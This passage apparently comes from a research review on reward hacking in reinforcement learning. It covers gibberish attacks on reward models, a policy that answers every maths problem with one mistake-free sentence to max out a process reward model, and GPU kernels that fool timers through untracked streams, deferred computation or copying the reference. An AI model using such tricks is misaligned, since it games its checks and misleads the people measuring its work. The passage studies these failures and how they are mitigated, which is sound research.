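In a second experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues left the reward unmodified and tested whether training would find extreme scores. They adapted the gibberish attack, training Qwen3-1.7B as the policy against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model received the policy's token IDs without the prompt and interpreted them using its own vocabulary, in which they stand for different text. Training used 5,000 prompts, with responses of up to 512 tokens in groups of eight. This time they applied a penalty, either KL or Rényi of order 2 or 4, again with β = 1. They used an older OpenAssistant reward model's score of the decoded text as a stand-in for true utility.

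Under the KL penalty, the target's score kept rising as divergence increased, while the other model's score rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, both scores tended to rise together and then level off. The target's scores also had a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties.

This is closer to a natural failure, since nobody stretched the reward. But the tails were measured on policies during training, while the theorem is about the tail under the base policy. A policy that produces exploits in only some answers will have a long upper tail in its scores, whatever the base policy's tail looked like. The OpenAssistant model's score is also a doubtful stand-in for true utility, because reading one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary scrambles the text. As in the first experiment, the decline came as divergence grew.

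### Reward hacking with scores between 0 and 1

Collapse under optimization can happen even when rewards have a narrow range, so it isn't a sign of heavy tails. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of the finished answer. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so no output can have an extreme reward in any useful sense.

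One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The only reward was a process reward model's score.

| Process reward model | Reward after training | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 3–4% at its peak |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 within 100 steps | 0% |

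The Qwen model penalizes the first wrong step. The policy learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mistake because it makes no mathematical claim.

With the Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 competition, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost none of its training problems.

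Training can reach extreme scores even when a direct search fails to find them. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to search for short token sequences that would raise the score of flawed solutions. For the small Skywork model, 100 such tokens raised the score from 0.24 to 0.95. For the Qwen model, 100 tokens left the score below where it started, yet training against the same model reached a perfect score. The search could only insert tokens into a flawed solution, while the policy was free to leave out the solution entirely.

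The size of these rewards hardly affected GRPO, since the advantages would have been the same if every score had been 1,000 times larger. A KL penalty can prevent such failures if β exceeds the exploit's extra reward per nat of surprisal. But a short, harmless-looking sentence may have a small surprisal under a chat model, which raises the β needed. For example, with a surprisal of 5 nats and an extra reward of 0.5, β would have to be above roughly 0.1.

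### Rewards from measured outcomes

Kwa and colleagues expect heavy-tailed errors to become more likely as rewards come from real-world outcomes instead of learned models. Program speed is a good example because researchers already train on it. A program's speed-up is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's running time. Fixing a timing error or finding a much better algorithm can change that ratio enormously. A trick that made a 100-millisecond program seem to take one microsecond would produce a measured speed-up of 100,000.

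*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. In the first runs, 82 of 250 kernels exploited a loophole by moving work to parallel streams that the timer didn't track, which produced an apparent overall speed-up of 18 times. GitHub users discovered another trick, in which a kernel returned a placeholder and put off the calculation until the timer had stopped.

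The researchers then treated large rewards as suspicious, much as the forum commenter had recommended. They remeasured any speed-up above 3 on a second processor and rejected it if the two results differed by 10% or more. This removes random timing errors, but a loophole in the timer would give the same false result twice, so when the reward jumped, another language model compared the code with a database of known tricks. The researchers also standardized the rewards and clipped them at ±1.5. They chose 1.5 because they considered a 1.5-fold speed-up already significant, but after standardization the number means 1.5 standard deviations, which can correspond to any speed-up.

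Some of the large speed-ups were genuine. One kernel ran 64 times faster because it replaced a full matrix multiplication with an operation that needs far less computation. Over all 250 tasks, the final median speed-up was 1.42, the mean 3.12 and the maximum 120, so a single kernel accounted for 15% of the total. An outlier check based on size alone can't distinguish discoveries from tricks. These figures also describe different tasks, while the theorems concern different outputs for the same prompt. Speed-ups can vary widely across tasks even if they vary little among the outputs for any one task.

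Many tricks produce no outlier. In *Kevin* (2025), another project on kernels, the model sometimes copied the reference program and received the reward for a correct answer with a speed-up of exactly 1. The researchers responded by giving zero reward to code that showed signs of copying. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of trick, including kernels that only copy their input and kernels that the program never calls.

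Other projects compress the reward before training. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) caps the speed-up at 16-fold and takes its logarithm, so that extreme results don't dominate. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the speed-up with four reward levels: −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 if it is also more than 5% faster than the standard version, and 3 if it is more than 5% faster than both the standard and the automatically compiled versions. They also trained a model on the raw speed-up for comparison.

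| Reward | Correct kernels | Faster than the compiled version | Typical speed-up over it (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed-up | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Four levels | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

Dai and colleagues trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average, so GRPO's cap didn't apply to the raw-reward run. They attribute that run's weaker result to outliers and to a bias toward kernels that are easy to speed up. The geometric mean gives little weight to a few enormous speed-ups, so the raw-reward run may have done better on the arithmetic mean, which it was trained to maximize. The wide-ranging reward made training less effective in this case, but nearly all of the run's kernels were still correct, so the policy didn't give up correct programs for a few extreme scores.
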